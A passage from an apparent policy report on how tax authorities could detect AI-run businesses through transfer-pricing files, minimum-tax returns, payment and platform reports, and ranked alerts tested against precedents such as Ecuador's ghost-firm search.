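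The affiliate's share could be smaller still. Groups often pass an outside supplier's bill on to affiliates without a mark-up. If 195 million of the 200 million euros were passed on this way, the affiliate would earn 10% of the remaining 5 million, or half a million euros, and the country-by-country report would give hardly any sign that the affiliate mattered.

An analyst can get around the choice of contract by adding up the group's figures for all countries. Whatever the affiliates charge each other, the group has 1,000 million euros of outside sales, 700 million of profit and no employees. Before the change it had the same sales, 250 million of profit and 10,000 employees. The analyst has to leave out sales between affiliates, which would otherwise be counted twice. The method works poorly for a group with several lines of business. If this one also ran hotels with 50,000 staff, losing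 its translators would lower its headcount by only a sixth.

### Profit where nobody works

An affiliate with 650 million euros of profit and no employees would attract an auditor's attention today, for reasons unrelated to AI. The OECD's 2017 handbook on using country-by-country reports lists large profits with little real activity as a sign of risk. Typically, a group has registered a patent or a brand in a low-tax country, charges its other companies for using it, and does the actual work elsewhere.

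Under OECD guidance, a company that supplies money but does not control the financial risk (a "cash box") may earn no more than a risk-free return. Suppose a cash box lends an affiliate 100 million euros at 12% interest when safe bonds pay 3%. The auditor would allow it at most 3 million euros a year and assign the other 9 million to whichever company controlled the risk.

Courts have taken a similar view of intangible assets. *Transfer Pricing 2026* (Mupela, Altıntaş et al., 2026) reviews European cases and concludes that courts want evidence that the company booking the profit has skilled staff, makes strategic decisions and oversees risk. In Swedish and Italian cases, courts gave more weight to the companies' conduct than to their formal contracts.

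Auditors would therefore probably notice the affiliate under the distributor contract, but they could easily mistake it for an ordinary shell company. Under the cost-plus contract, they might not notice anything. Most of the profit would be at home, where the group pays 25% tax on it, and the home authority would gain no revenue by finding out why nobody works there. So a warning system can use the auditors' measure, profit compared with number of employees, but it has to apply it in high-tax countries too.

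### Why agents unsettle the rules

The emphasis on people is fairly recent. EY's *OECD releases final transfer-pricing guidance on risk and recognition* (2015) describes how the OECD revised its guidance in October 2015 to align profit with where groups create value. Much of the analysis now depends on two tests.

A company that bears a risk, such as the risk that a new service fails, can expect a higher profit for it. To claim that profit under transfer-pricing rules, the company must control the risk, meaning that it can decide whether to take the risk and how to respond to it, and actually makes those decisions. Signing a decision that someone else already made doesn't count as control. The company also needs enough money to absorb a loss.

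Legal ownership of an intangible asset doesn't by itself entitle a company to the profit from it. Auditors look at who carried out or controlled the asset's development, enhancement, maintenance, protection and exploitation (DEMPE). For a translation system, that would include the people who built it, fixed its errors and decided which markets to enter.

Both tests become hard to apply when agents do these things. Collier and van Elzelingen (2026) point out in *AI and the Reliance on Decision-Making Tests in the Income Allocation Rules* that the rules don't expressly require a natural person to make the decisions. But they assume that somebody identifiable made them, in a country that an auditor can determine. If an agent in the translation group decides to cut prices in Brazil, an auditor could find out when it did so and on which computer, but the rules don't make clear where the decision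 took place for tax purposes.

The group could name a manager who approves the agent's proposals. Whether she controls the risk would depend on whether she ever rejects one, and the same test separates a supervised AI-run business from an unsupervised one. A transfer-pricing audit is therefore one of the few times a tax authority already has a reason to ask who really makes the decisions.

If the auditor finds that nobody in the group controls the risk, the OECD guidelines offer little help. They treat this as an exceptional case that calls for rigorous analysis, because independent companies would rarely end up in it, but unsupervised agents could make it common.

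Judging affiliates by their conduct had critics before agents became capable. In a December 2025 post on the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Oxford Business Tax Blog*, Collier and Ian Dykes described difficulties with the approach. Agents may therefore be making an existing weakness worse. Collier and van Elzelingen also suggest this when they argue that AI exposes how far the tests depend on decision-makers whom an auditor can identify and locate.

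### Four answers to where the profit belongs

Latif (2024) observes in *Why the U.N. Must Put AI and Data on the Tax Agenda* that a group can put its research, intellectual property and data processing in different countries, so tax authorities struggle to establish where value arises. Proposals for dividing the profit differ mainly in which locations they favor.

Assigning profit according to where the human supervisors work would change the present rules least. Those rules assign profit partly by "significant people functions", though AI is doing more of this work. The approach fits the question that Starkov, Braukmann and colleagues ask in *The Impact of AI Tools on Transfer Pricing and Value Creation* about groups that use AI to make their existing business more efficient. Starkov and colleagues especially emphasize who controls the risk of investing in AI, since some of the investments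 will fail. People may well keep deciding whether to make these investments after they have handed over the daily work.

But the location of very few people would then determine where a great deal of profit goes. Suppose the translation group keeps 40 supervisors, 30 at home and ten at the affiliate, and ignore their pay. If auditors divided the 700 million euros by headcount, 525 million would go to the home company and 175 million to the affiliate. Each supervisor would account for 17.5 million, compared with 25,000 for each of the 10,000 employees before. Moving ten more supervisors abroad would shift another 175 million. Auditors would also consider what the supervisors do, but the group would still have an incentive to relocate a few of them.

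If profit follows ownership of the AI, there may be two owners to consider. An independent company that made the underlying model already receives a market price for it, included in the 200 million euros. The affiliate may own what the group has built on top of the model, such as its instructions to the agents and its archive of past translations. The home authority could object that no independent company would pay 850 million for work it could buy for 200 million, so the affiliate would have to show that its own assets were worth the difference. If its agents built those assets without much human direction, the DEMPE test might not support its claim. TaxTalk's *Transfer Pricing in the AI Era* argues that the test must adapt to autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

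A server has a physical location, and under the OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty it can be a permanent establishment, meaning a taxable presence in a country, even if nobody works there. But the OECD's method for assigning profit to a permanent establishment is based on what people do, so a server with no staff would receive little. Lawyers are debating whether the concept of a permanent establishment is adequate. In May 2026, one issue of Tax Notes International carried two articles on the subject, one subtitled "Why Article 5 of the OECD Model Tax Convention Fails". Nyamongo's *Rethinking the nexus rules in the age of artificial intelligence* traces the difficulty to concepts that lawmakers developed for businesses built around people and territory.

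A rule that favored servers would also favor rich countries. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that a handful of developed countries hold most of the advanced chips needed to run leading AI models. They propose taxing AI where customers use it, through a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers bill. This approach is attractive mainly because customers are harder to move than servers or software. However, the surcharge would apply only to final consumption, so the translation group would not owe it on AI services it buys to serve its own customers.

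A formula can combine several of these answers. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the value that automation adds among countries by a weighted average of each country's share of service use, revenue, users and physical operations. The legal owner would still owe the tax. Suppose all the translation group's customers are in the home country, its servers are with the affiliate, and the four weights are equal. The home country would then have all of the first three shares and none of the fourth, so it would tax 75% of the automated value under either contract. The equal weights are my assumption, and countries with many servers and few customers would push for different ones.

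None of these answers is about to become law. The OECD's latest work on services between affiliates, a draft of June 2026, keeps the existing principles and adds 21 examples. The detailed summary in EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on 'Revisions to Chapter VII'* (2026) does not mention AI, but it lists evidence that would help an auditor looking for agents, such as emails, internal approvals, IT tickets and a breakdown of the work. Groups would produce this evidence to justify their prices, so an auditor could check it for signs of who did the work without needing a new reporting rule.

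The separate talks on taxing the digital economy may not cover AI either. Bloomberg Tax's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026) reports that Rebecca Burch of the US Treasury argued in June that including AI would make the problem too hard to define and keep the talks from ever moving forward. International Tax Review's *Pillar One* reports that the OECD expects to publish a report on digital taxation by the end of 2026. For now, groups with similar agents can defend quite different ways of dividing their profits, so an analyst should not expect AI-run business to leave one typical pattern in any country.

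### The minimum tax and its allowance for wages

The global minimum tax calculation directly includes wages. The tax applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least 750 million euros. A group that pays less than 15% tax on its profit in a country generally owes a top-up to 15%. The rules exempt some profit from the top-up in proportion to the group's payroll and tangible assets there, since a company with staff and buildings is less likely to be a shell. For 2026 the exempt amount is 9.4% of payroll plus 7.4% of the value of tangible assets. Both rates fall each year until they reach 5% in 2033.

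In this version of the distributor contract example, the affiliate pays 10% tax. If it employed the 10,000 translators for 600 million euros and its other purchases stayed at their old level of 150 million, it would make a profit of 200 million. Its payroll would exempt 56.4 million of that, and a 5% top-up on the rest would be about 7.2 million. With agents, it makes a profit of 650 million and has no payroll, so the top-up is 32.5 million. If it bought computers worth 300 million to run the agents itself, they would exempt 22.2 million of profit. It would usually get no such exemption for computing bought as a cloud service.

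The exclusion is too small to keep people employed, because at these rates another euro of wages exempts 9.4 cents of profit and saves less than half a cent of top-up tax. Advisers in Financier Worldwide's *Transfer pricing 2026* (2026) do report that the exclusions have led some groups to review where they keep their operations and profit. The OECD (2026) found no evidence in 2024 data that the minimum tax had reduced investment or employment, but agents could do little paid work that year.

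The minimum-tax return may be more useful for detection than the tax itself. A group that claims the exclusion has to report its payroll costs in each country, which the country-by-country report omits. An analyst could divide each country's payroll costs by the group's revenue there and track the ratio from year to year. However, many groups can avoid the full calculation by passing a simpler test. Under a deal reached in January 2026, groups with an American parent can also escape the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned elsewhere, though a country can still apply its own minimum tax to profits those groups earn within its borders.

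### Size, delay and permitted use

Most countries also require country-by-country reports only from groups with at least 750 million euros in annual revenue. When the OECD chose this threshold, it estimated that 85% to 90% of multinational groups would fall below it, but that the rest had about 90% of corporate revenue. The reports are therefore more useful for tracking changes in large groups than for finding new AI-run firms. A group can also fall below the threshold by cutting its prices. If competition forced the translation group to halve its prices, its sales would fall to 500 million euros, and it would soon stop filing even though it translated as much as before.

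Country-by-country reports arrive long after the year they cover. A group whose financial year matches the calendar year has until the end of 2027 to file its report for 2026, and other countries may not receive it until the end of March 2028. If AI-run firms had 10% of an industry's sales in the middle of 2026 and their share doubled every year, it would be about 28% by the filing deadline and 34% by the time foreign authorities received the report. The reports are therefore too late to provide the first alert, but they can help confirm one that came from payroll or invoices.

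Tax authorities may use country-by-country reports only for certain purposes. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) describes them as useful for high-level assessment of transfer-pricing and related tax risks. The OECD's conditions also allow economic and statistical analysis, which should cover estimating how many large groups are growing without staff. An authority may not adjust a company's tax based on the report alone, and it probably may not use the reports to list groups to question about AI for non-tax reasons. The OECD publishes anonymized totals from the reports, but these combine many groups, so they would not reveal one group's use of agents.

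Public reports avoid some of these restrictions. Under a separate EU law, large groups operating in the EU must publish their revenue, profit, tax and number of employees, with separate figures for each EU country and mostly a single total for the rest of the world. For groups that use the calendar year, the first reports are generally due by the end of December 2026. The missing detail matters little because an analyst would add up the countries anyway, and researchers outside the tax authority can calculate the same totals.

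## Looking for business outside the invoice system

VAT records and country-by-country reports contain little or nothing about a small AI-run firm that sells to the public. For such firms, tax authorities can also use reports from payment companies, online platforms and crypto exchanges, which handle the money or find the customers. These companies know what a seller received, but they often can't tell whether an agent did the selling.

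### How agents pay and get paid

The simplest way for an agent to pay is with its owner's card, like the one Andon Market's founders gave Luna. The bank knows whose card it is, but neither the bank nor the supplier has any sign that an agent used it. The agent's earnings also go into its owner's account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that everything an agent does today ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys.

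Newer schemes make the agent more visible. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis from the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, describes the last four in this table.

| Scheme | How it works | Who can tell that an agent paid | Who knows the person or company behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks' own schemes, such as Mastercard Agent Pay | A token issued for the agent replaces the card number | The network and the card's bank | The card's bank |
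| AP2, from Google | The user signs a "mandate" that limits what the agent may buy | Whoever receives the mandate | The firm that holds the user's account |
| ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe | A customer buys from a shop inside a conversation with an AI assistant | The assistant's operator and the shop | The assistant's operator and the payment firm |
| MPP, from Stripe and Tempo | Software pays other software for services such as the use of an AI model | The seller knows only that software paid | The payer's account provider, if there is one |
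| x402 | Software pays in stablecoins as part of a web request | The seller knows only that software paid | An exchange, if it holds the payer's wallet; otherwise perhaps nobody |

A mandate comes closest to what a tax analyst would want, because it connects a purchase to the person who allowed it. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes mandates as signed instructions that define what an agent can do and within what limits, but tax authorities don't routinely receive them. Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that one account may serve several agents, so the account holder's name doesn't identify the agent that acted. Gong suggests that firms keep the mandate, price quote, payment and delivery receipt together for each purchase, but there is no common standard for such a file yet.

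Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. In an x402 payment, a program requests something from a website, such as the translation of a paragraph, and the site returns a price. The program signs a payment authorization and repeats the request. A company called a facilitator checks the signature and posts the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger, and the site delivers the translation. Cards are a poor fit for such purchases because, as Xu notes, processors charge a minimum of about $0.30 per payment. Bitquery, an analytics firm, puts the median x402 payment at $0.006 on Base, a blockchain that carries much of x402's traffic.

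### How much money moves this way

x402 is the only one of the four newer standards whose whole volume outsiders can measure, because its payments are public. The headline figures are large. CryptoSlate reports that x402's public dashboard showed about 75 million transactions worth $24 million in 30 days.

Most such payments are not ordinary purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over the 280 days to June 23, 2026. It traces where each wallet's money came from and went next, and groups wallets that appear to be linked.

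| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to their operator's own hub and none to an outside seller, and 98% of the money returned to the wallet that had supplied it. Only $187,861 of the $44.1 million can be shown to have reached a service in x402's main public catalog from a payer with no known link to it. The translation agency sells more than that in a quarter. Genuine trade could be much larger, because private services aren't in the catalog, but Ling and colleagues put the upper limit at $20.3 million.

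Hodge starts with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. After removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, Hodge attributes between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million to agents, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million. Both ends of this range depend on the assumption that an agent's payments vary in size, while a script repeats the same payment. Ling and colleagues point out that an agent using a metered service would also pay the same amount repeatedly. Hodge accepts that the test may miss such agents, so the true share could be higher.

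The number of payments would be a poor warning signal. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, a fifth of the 136.7 million payments in Ling and colleagues' data. A system that counted transactions could have raised an alert about these wallets, even though they sold nothing. Facilitators paid the ledger fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all the payments. The amount of money that reaches unrelated sellers is a better measure, though so far it is very small.

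Forecasts are far larger. McKinsey estimates that AI agents could arrange $3 trillion to $5 trillion of sales a year by 2030. But that total includes sales by ordinary shops to people whose AI assistants do the buying, such as a pair of shoes, so it is not a forecast of AI-run business.

### What payment firms, platforms and exchanges report

Four existing reports cover some of this activity.

| Report | Who files it | What it contains | Minimum | Timing |
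|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1099-K, United States | Card processors, payment apps and marketplaces | Gross payments to each seller | None for cards; for apps and marketplaces, over $20,000 and over 200 payments a year | Yearly |
| Form 1099-DA, United States | Crypto brokers, including some payment processors | Customers' sales of digital assets | Usually $10,000 a year for stablecoins; $600 for other payments through a processor | Sales from 2025 |
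| DAC7, European Union | Online platforms | Each seller's earnings and number of jobs or sales | None for services; excludes sellers of goods with fewer than 30 sales worth up to €2,000 in total | Activity from 2023, due by January 31 |
| Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF), from the OECD; DAC8 in the EU | Crypto exchanges and similar firms | Customers' purchases, sales and transfers | None for most; over $50,000 for a payment reported as a retail purchase | In the EU, activity from 2026 |

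Each report would list an agent's account under the name of the person or company that opened it. None has a field for agents.

Form 1099-K is especially useful because the United States has no VAT. Card processors must report even a one-cent payment, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025). For apps and marketplaces, Congress restored a higher threshold in 2025, which requires a report only when a seller receives more than $20,000 and has more than 200 transactions. An agency that did 150 jobs at $1,000 each through a marketplace would earn $150,000 without the marketplace having to file a federal report. The form covers what a seller receives, not what it buys, so it would not show spending on AI. Payments through an automated clearing house, which handles ordinary bank transfers, are also exempt, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K frequently asked questions* (2025).

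Form 1099-DA is meant to help the IRS tax gains on digital assets. If a customer pays for a translation with digital coins through a processor, the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1099-DA* treat the payment as a sale of the coins, so the report would concern the customer rather than the translator. The translator would appear only on exchanging the coins for dollars through a broker. These rules may change. *Congress introduces bills to overhaul digital asset tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a House committee held a hearing on such bills in June.

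DAC8 covers stablecoins, and IBFD's *DAC8's rollout across the EU* (2026) lists both people and companies among the customers whose transactions firms must report. Regnology's *Eighth Directive on Administrative Cooperation (DAC8)* adds that exchanges collect each customer's name, address and tax number, and identify the people who control each company. That could help identify who is behind an AI-run company. However, exchanges don't have to identify those people if the company earns most of its income from trade, as the translation agency does.

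### A sale through a platform

Suppose a customer in the agency's own country orders a 500-euro translation through a freelance marketplace that keeps a 10% commission.

| Step | Record | Does the tax authority receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer places the order | The platform's order log | No |
| The customer pays by card | The bank's and the platform's payment records | No |
| Agents translate the text | The AI supplier's usage log and monthly bill | Only the bill, through the VAT records |
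| The platform pays the agency 450 euros | The platform's DAC7 report, under the agency's name | Yes, by the end of the following January |
| The agency declares the sale | The VAT return, and any electronic invoice | Yes |

The platform reports payments after deducting its commission, so an analyst has to add back the 50 euros before comparing the report with the VAT return. Otherwise the agency would appear to have declared too much.

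It is unclear whether the platform has to report the sale. DAC7 covers "personal services", which the law defines as work "performed by one or more individuals", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *DAC7 and Digital Content Creators*. A platform could argue that this excludes a translation done entirely by agents, though if the owner checked the text, her work might be enough to include it. In practice, platforms will probably report both kinds of sale, since they rarely know how a seller does the work. The freelance platform Malt states in *About the DAC7* that it reports every provider who delivered a personal service and received payment during the year.

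If platforms do report such sales, the number of jobs could be as useful as the earnings. For an agency with no employees that took 5,000 small jobs a month, the platform would report about 15,000 a quarter, too many for one owner to do by hand. Sellers of recorded courses can also have thousands of customers and no staff, but VATupdate's *OECD updates FAQs on Model Reporting Rules for Digital Platforms* (2023) explains that a personal service has to be adapted to the customer, which excludes recordings. The analyst would still have to rule out freelancers doing the work.

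Automation might also change who charges the VAT. In Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026), Aleksandra Bal of the payment company Stripe explains that when an app controls a sale, EU law can treat the app as the seller. The rule covers electronically supplied services, which EU law defines as essentially automated, with minimal human involvement, so a translation by agents might qualify even though a human translator's would not. The agency would then sell to the app instead of to thousands of customers, and the app's operator would hold the details of each sale.

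Platform reports arrive too late to give a first alert. An AI-run share of 10% in July 2026 that doubled every year would be about 15% by the time the reports arrived at the end of January. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) says authorities still have trouble identifying taxpayers and matching the platform data to national records. It would create a tool for checking tax numbers.

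### A sale paid in stablecoins

Now suppose a foreign customer's agent buys a 17-euro translation through x402 and pays about $20 in stablecoins.

| Step | Record | Does the tax authority receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's agent accepts the price and signs the payment | Logs on both sides' computers | No |
| The facilitator posts the payment | A public ledger entry with two wallet addresses, the amount and the time | It can look, but the entry has no names and doesn't describe the service |
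| The coins reach the agency | If an exchange holds the wallet, part of a yearly total under the agency's name; if not, nothing further | Only if an exchange holds the wallet |
| The agency exchanges the coins for euros | The exchange's DAC8 report | Yes, in a yearly total |
| The agency declares the sale | The VAT return | Yes, if the agency includes it |

The exchange's report would show how many coins the agency received or sold, but not necessarily why. A translation business that converts its earnings can look like an investor who cashes in savings. The separate category for retail purchases would leave out a $20 payment because it has a $50,000 minimum.

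x402 facilitators seem to fall outside the American rules. The IRS defines a processor of digital asset payments as a broker that receives assets from one party and pays another. Ling and colleagues say a facilitator only passes on the payer's instruction, and the coins go directly to the seller.

The crypto reports are also the slowest of the four. The European Commission's *DAC8* page gives September 30, 2027 as the deadline for EU countries to exchange data for 2026. An authority could wait 20 months to learn from another EU country about a payment made in January 2026.

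### Why gaps remain

Most very small payments go unreported because lawmakers set minimum amounts to spare firms and officials the cost of reports that bring in little tax. An American seller who received the median x402 payment of $0.006 would need about 1.7 million payments to reach the $10,000 stablecoin threshold. Hodge observes that agents' payments are below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold. Lower thresholds would catch more of these payments but increase reporting costs. The European Commission estimates that DAC7 costs businesses around 452 million euros a year, and it has proposed to exempt more sellers of goods by raising their limit to 3,000 euros and dropping the test based on the number of sales. European Commission (2026) estimates that this would remove over 10 million sellers from the reports. The change would not affect sellers of services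 such as translation, and EY (2026) notes that all member states would have to agree to it.

Self-held wallets leave a different gap. Their owners control the keys, so no exchange identifies the customer or reports transfers, and the wallet might belong to an agent with no known owner. American rules exempt companies that only supply wallet software. *The Government Just Dropped Its Plan to Track Your Crypto Wallet* (Rios, 2026) reports that the United States withdrew two proposed rules on self-held wallets in October. The owner still owes tax on the income, but the tax authority has to rely on the owner to declare it.

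Sellers abroad are harder to see because each country can impose reporting duties mainly on firms within its reach. In general, only American brokers file Form 1099-DA, and DAC7 mostly covers sellers who live in the EU. An older EU system covers part of this gap. Since 2024, EU payment firms have reported cross-border payments every quarter for anyone who receives more than 25 such payments in that quarter, including recipients outside the EU. These reports arrive much sooner than the yearly ones and could reveal a foreign seller whose receipts were growing quickly, but the seller's payroll filing would still be in another country.

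## Combining the records into an alert, and testing it

Each kind of record is consistent with several explanations, and combining a firm's records rules out some of them. No tax authority is known to do this to find AI-run businesses, but an authority could borrow most of the method from its anti-fraud work.

### From separate records to a ranked list

An analyst would first link the records by taxpayer number, so that each row of a table holds a firm's sales, purchases, AI spending, wages and headcount for one quarter. Companies in the same group should share a row. If the payroll and VAT systems use different numbers, the analyst has to match names and addresses instead, and a missed match can make a firm seem to have sales but no staff.

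The next step is to calculate each firm's signals, such as wages per 100 euros of sales, value added per employee and AI purchases per 100 euros of sales. Each signal should be compared with those of other firms in the industry and with the firm's own figure from a year earlier. Four invented translation businesses show why both comparisons are needed.

| Business | Compared with its industry | Compared with its own past | Place in the ranking |
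|---|---|---|---|
| The agency that replaced ten employees with agents | Very unusual | Changed sharply | High |
| A translator who has always worked alone and sells 60,000 euros a year | No wages, but ordinary sales for one person | Unchanged | Low |
| An agency whose sales and payroll both halved in a slump | Ordinary, because its rivals shrank too | Changed sharply | Low |
| A new agency with no staff and a million euros in sales | Very unusual | No past to compare | High, on a separate list |

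A simple way to rank firms is to average their percentiles. Suppose the translation agency has lower wages per 100 euros of sales than 97% of its industry, higher AI spending than 95%, and a bigger drop in its wage ratio than 99%. Its score is 97. A fully staffed agency with the same AI spending might be at 95 on that signal but only 30 and 40 on the others, for a score of 55. A machine-learning model might rank firms better, but it needs many confirmed cases to learn from. An average is also easier for an official to explain to an owner who asks why her firm is near the top.

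Officials then check a random sample by hand, including some firms from the bottom of the ranking. If they checked only the top, they would learn how many flags were wrong but not how many AI-run firms the ranking had missed. For each firm, an official looks at the invoices and AI bills and asks the owner who accepts orders, sets prices and approves purchases. The analyst can then drop the signals that did not help, adjust the rest and repeat the exercise. These checks have to continue for as long as the system runs, because some owners will learn what triggers a flag and could avoid it, for example by adding a relative to an empty payroll.

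### Ecuador's search for ghost firms

The closest precedent is the 2016 search by Ecuador's tax authority for ghost firms, which issue fake invoices that let their clients claim false deductions. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the search worked.

The authority drew up a list of candidates from audits, whistle-blowers and tax records. It looked especially for firms that had filed no return or declared very little income, even though other firms reported large purchases from them. It then tried to contact each candidate. If officials could not find a firm at its registered address and it did not answer emails, they listed it on the authority's website as a potential ghost. Firms listed by mistake could have their names removed by proving that they existed. About 7% of the candidates dropped out during this process, which left 811.

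The researchers joined this list to firms' purchase records, social security data and ownership records. In 2015 more than 7,000 firms, about 5% of those that could have, claimed deductions for purchases from at least one of the 811. Those purchases made up 14% of the value of the average client's claimed purchases. From 2010 to 2015, clients reported $2.1 billion of purchases from ghost firms.

The authority sent 2,382 notices to 1,589 companies that were clients of the ghost firms. Pursuing the ghost firms themselves would have achieved little, since their registered owners may be dead or victims of identity theft, and a new ghost firm can open as soon as an old one closes. Each notice listed the false deductions the authority had found and gave the company ten business days to correct its return. Only a quarter of the notices led to a correction within 90 days, but the companies that responded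 declared an extra $20.6 million in income tax, 81% more than they had originally declared. The notices cost almost nothing to send.

Carrillo and colleagues also tested the list against the size and timing of individual invoices, which the authority had not looked at when it chose its candidates. The listed firms stood out in both respects. Of the purchases from ghost firms, 6.5% were exact multiples of $500, compared with 0.7% of the same clients' purchases from other firms. Ghost invoices more than doubled in December, when clients know how much profit they need to hide. Many were for just under $5,000, the amount above which Ecuador requires payment through a bank or card. An analyst could test an AI alert in the same way by leaving one signal out of the ranking, such as the hour at which invoices go out, and then checking whether the top-ranked firms are unusual in that respect.

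Two features of Ecuador's search would not carry over to AI-run firms. The search began with purchases that buyers reported but the seller had not declared, whereas an honest AI-run firm's records agree with everyone else's. An AI-run firm would also probably answer the tax authority's email within seconds, so a lack of reply would not identify it. Ecuador's search also does not show how many firms such a method misses, because Carrillo and colleagues treat the 811 firms as a lower bound and do not estimate the total.

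Writing to clients is easier to copy. An AI-run business with a mailbox for an address could disappear quickly, but an authority could still ask its AI supplier, its payment company and its larger customers about it.

### Why an AI-run business can look like a fake one

An AI-run business has large sales or profits and no staff, but so do several kinds of company that do little or no real work.

| Company | What it has in common with an AI-run business | Records that should separate them |
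|---|---|---|
| Ghost firm | Large invoices, no staff, often a recent registration | Its VAT return, which may declare almost no sales; payment reports, which would show little money arriving; few purchases of any kind |
| Holding company, which owns shares in other companies | High profit, no staff | Its company tax return, where most of the income is dividends and interest |
| Shell company inside a group | Large sales or profit, no staff | Invoices and transfer-pricing files, which would show that its customers are affiliates |

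The translation agency would differ from all three because it buys 200,000 euros of AI services a year and receives money from many unrelated customers. Checking for both should settle most cases. The check would fail for a firm that has no AI bill because it runs a downloaded model on its own computers, and it could fail for a shell that holds the AI contract for a whole group. Some firms may also belong in two categories, since a criminal could have agents run a ghost firm.

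AI-run businesses may also make ghost firms harder to catch. At present, if a company with no employees has invoiced a million euros for translations, an auditor has good reason to doubt that the work was done. Once agents can translate, the owner can plausibly say that they did it. The auditor would then need to see the company's AI bills, and a careful fraudster could buy a modest amount of AI services to have bills to present.

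### The EU's abandoned test for shell companies

The EU came close to writing the assumption that real businesses have people into law. European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive laying down rules to prevent the misuse* (2021), known as Unshell, set out three conditions that together marked a company as a possible shell:

- More than 75% of its revenue over the previous two years was of certain kinds, mainly passive income such as interest, dividends, royalties and rent.
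- It was active across borders, for example because at least 60% of that income came from abroad or went abroad.
- It had outsourced both its day-to-day administration and its decisions on significant functions.

A company that met all three would have had to report on its resources. Listed companies and companies with at least five full-time staff of their own doing the relevant work would have been exempt. PwC's *EU draft directive to end the misuse of shell entities for tax* lists some of the resources the Commission had in mind, including an active bank account and managers or employees who live in the right country. A company that lacked any of them would have been presumed a shell and could have lost tax benefits, but it would have had the right to prove otherwise.

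The translation agency would not have met the first condition, because it earns its money by selling translations to unrelated customers. A large group might have, because the Commission also counted income from services that a company outsources to its affiliates. In the earlier example of a group with 1,000 million euros in sales, the home company sells translations that agents at a foreign affiliate produce, so all of its income would have counted. Under the distributor contract, it pays 850 million of that abroad, which is over the 60% limit. Under the cost-plus contract, it pays only 220 million abroad and would have stayed under the limit if its customers were all at home. The third condition is harder to apply, because the proposal does not specify whether a company that lets an AI agent make its decisions has outsourced them.

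In the Commission's public consultation, most of the 50 respondents agreed that having no bank account of its own was a sign that a company was a shell, but they did not agree about the number of employees. The case for relying on headcount is weaker now that AI agents can do paid work.

Unshell needed the unanimous agreement of member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2022). They could not reach it, and the proposal never became law. The Council gave up in June 2025, according to Elvinger Hoss' *ATAD 3 / Unshell Directive proposal officially dropped!* (2025). Macfarlanes' *European Commission's tax simplification package and the future of the Unshell substance* reports that finance ministers concluded that changes to existing disclosure rules could achieve the same aims. In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal within six months, partly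 because of the lack of progress and the potential burden (Council of the European Union, *ECOFIN report on tax issues*, 2025). In June 2026 the Council's *ECOFIN report on tax issues* (2026) still described the withdrawal as announced, and Lexgo's *The European Commission adopts its tax simplification package* gave 2026 as the expected year for it.

Part of the idea may survive. EU law requires companies and their advisers to report certain cross-border arrangements, including some that involve companies without adequate staff or premises. The Commission's proposed rewrite of the reporting rules, published in June 2026, does not contain the Unshell tests, but EY's *European Commission publishes proposals on Tax Omnibus and DAC recast* (2026) reports that a later act of the Council would develop the criteria for such companies. Its drafters will have to decide whether a company that does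 real work with AI agents has adequate staff. If they use headcount alone, the reports will mix AI-run businesses with shells, but the reports could help distinguish the two if they also had to state whether people or agents do the work.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 1,000,000 firms are AI-run. A test based on payroll and sales flags 80% of the AI-run firms and 2% of the others. A second check, based on purchases from AI suppliers, covers only the flagged firms. It confirms 90% of the AI-run ones and 5% of the rest.

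| | AI-run firms | Other firms | Total | Share that are AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 | 3.9% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 720 | 999 | 1,719 | 42% |

After the first test, about 25 of every 26 flags are wrong. If an official needed one day to examine each firm, working through the 20,780 flags would take about 94 people a full year, while the 1,719 would take eight. Making the first test sensitive enough to catch every AI-run firm would raise the share of correct flags only from 3.9% to 4.8%, whereas halving the rate of false alarms to 1% would raise it to 7.4%.

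The 42% depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that a firm wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is doubtful, because one unusual feature can cause both checks to wrongly flag the same firm. Many corporate groups employ their staff through one company and buy and sell through another. The trading company has large sales and no payroll, so the first check flags it. It also pays for all the group's AI software, so the second check flags it too, even though its sister company employs hundreds of people.

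Suppose a quarter of the 19,980 false alarms are companies of this kind, and the second check wrongly confirms 60% of them and 5% of the others. The list would then contain 3,746 false alarms instead of 999, and only 16% of its flags would be correct. Better records of group ownership would remove this error. Other errors will be harder to foresee, so the authority should measure how often the second check is wrong on firms that the first check has flagged, rather than on firms in general.

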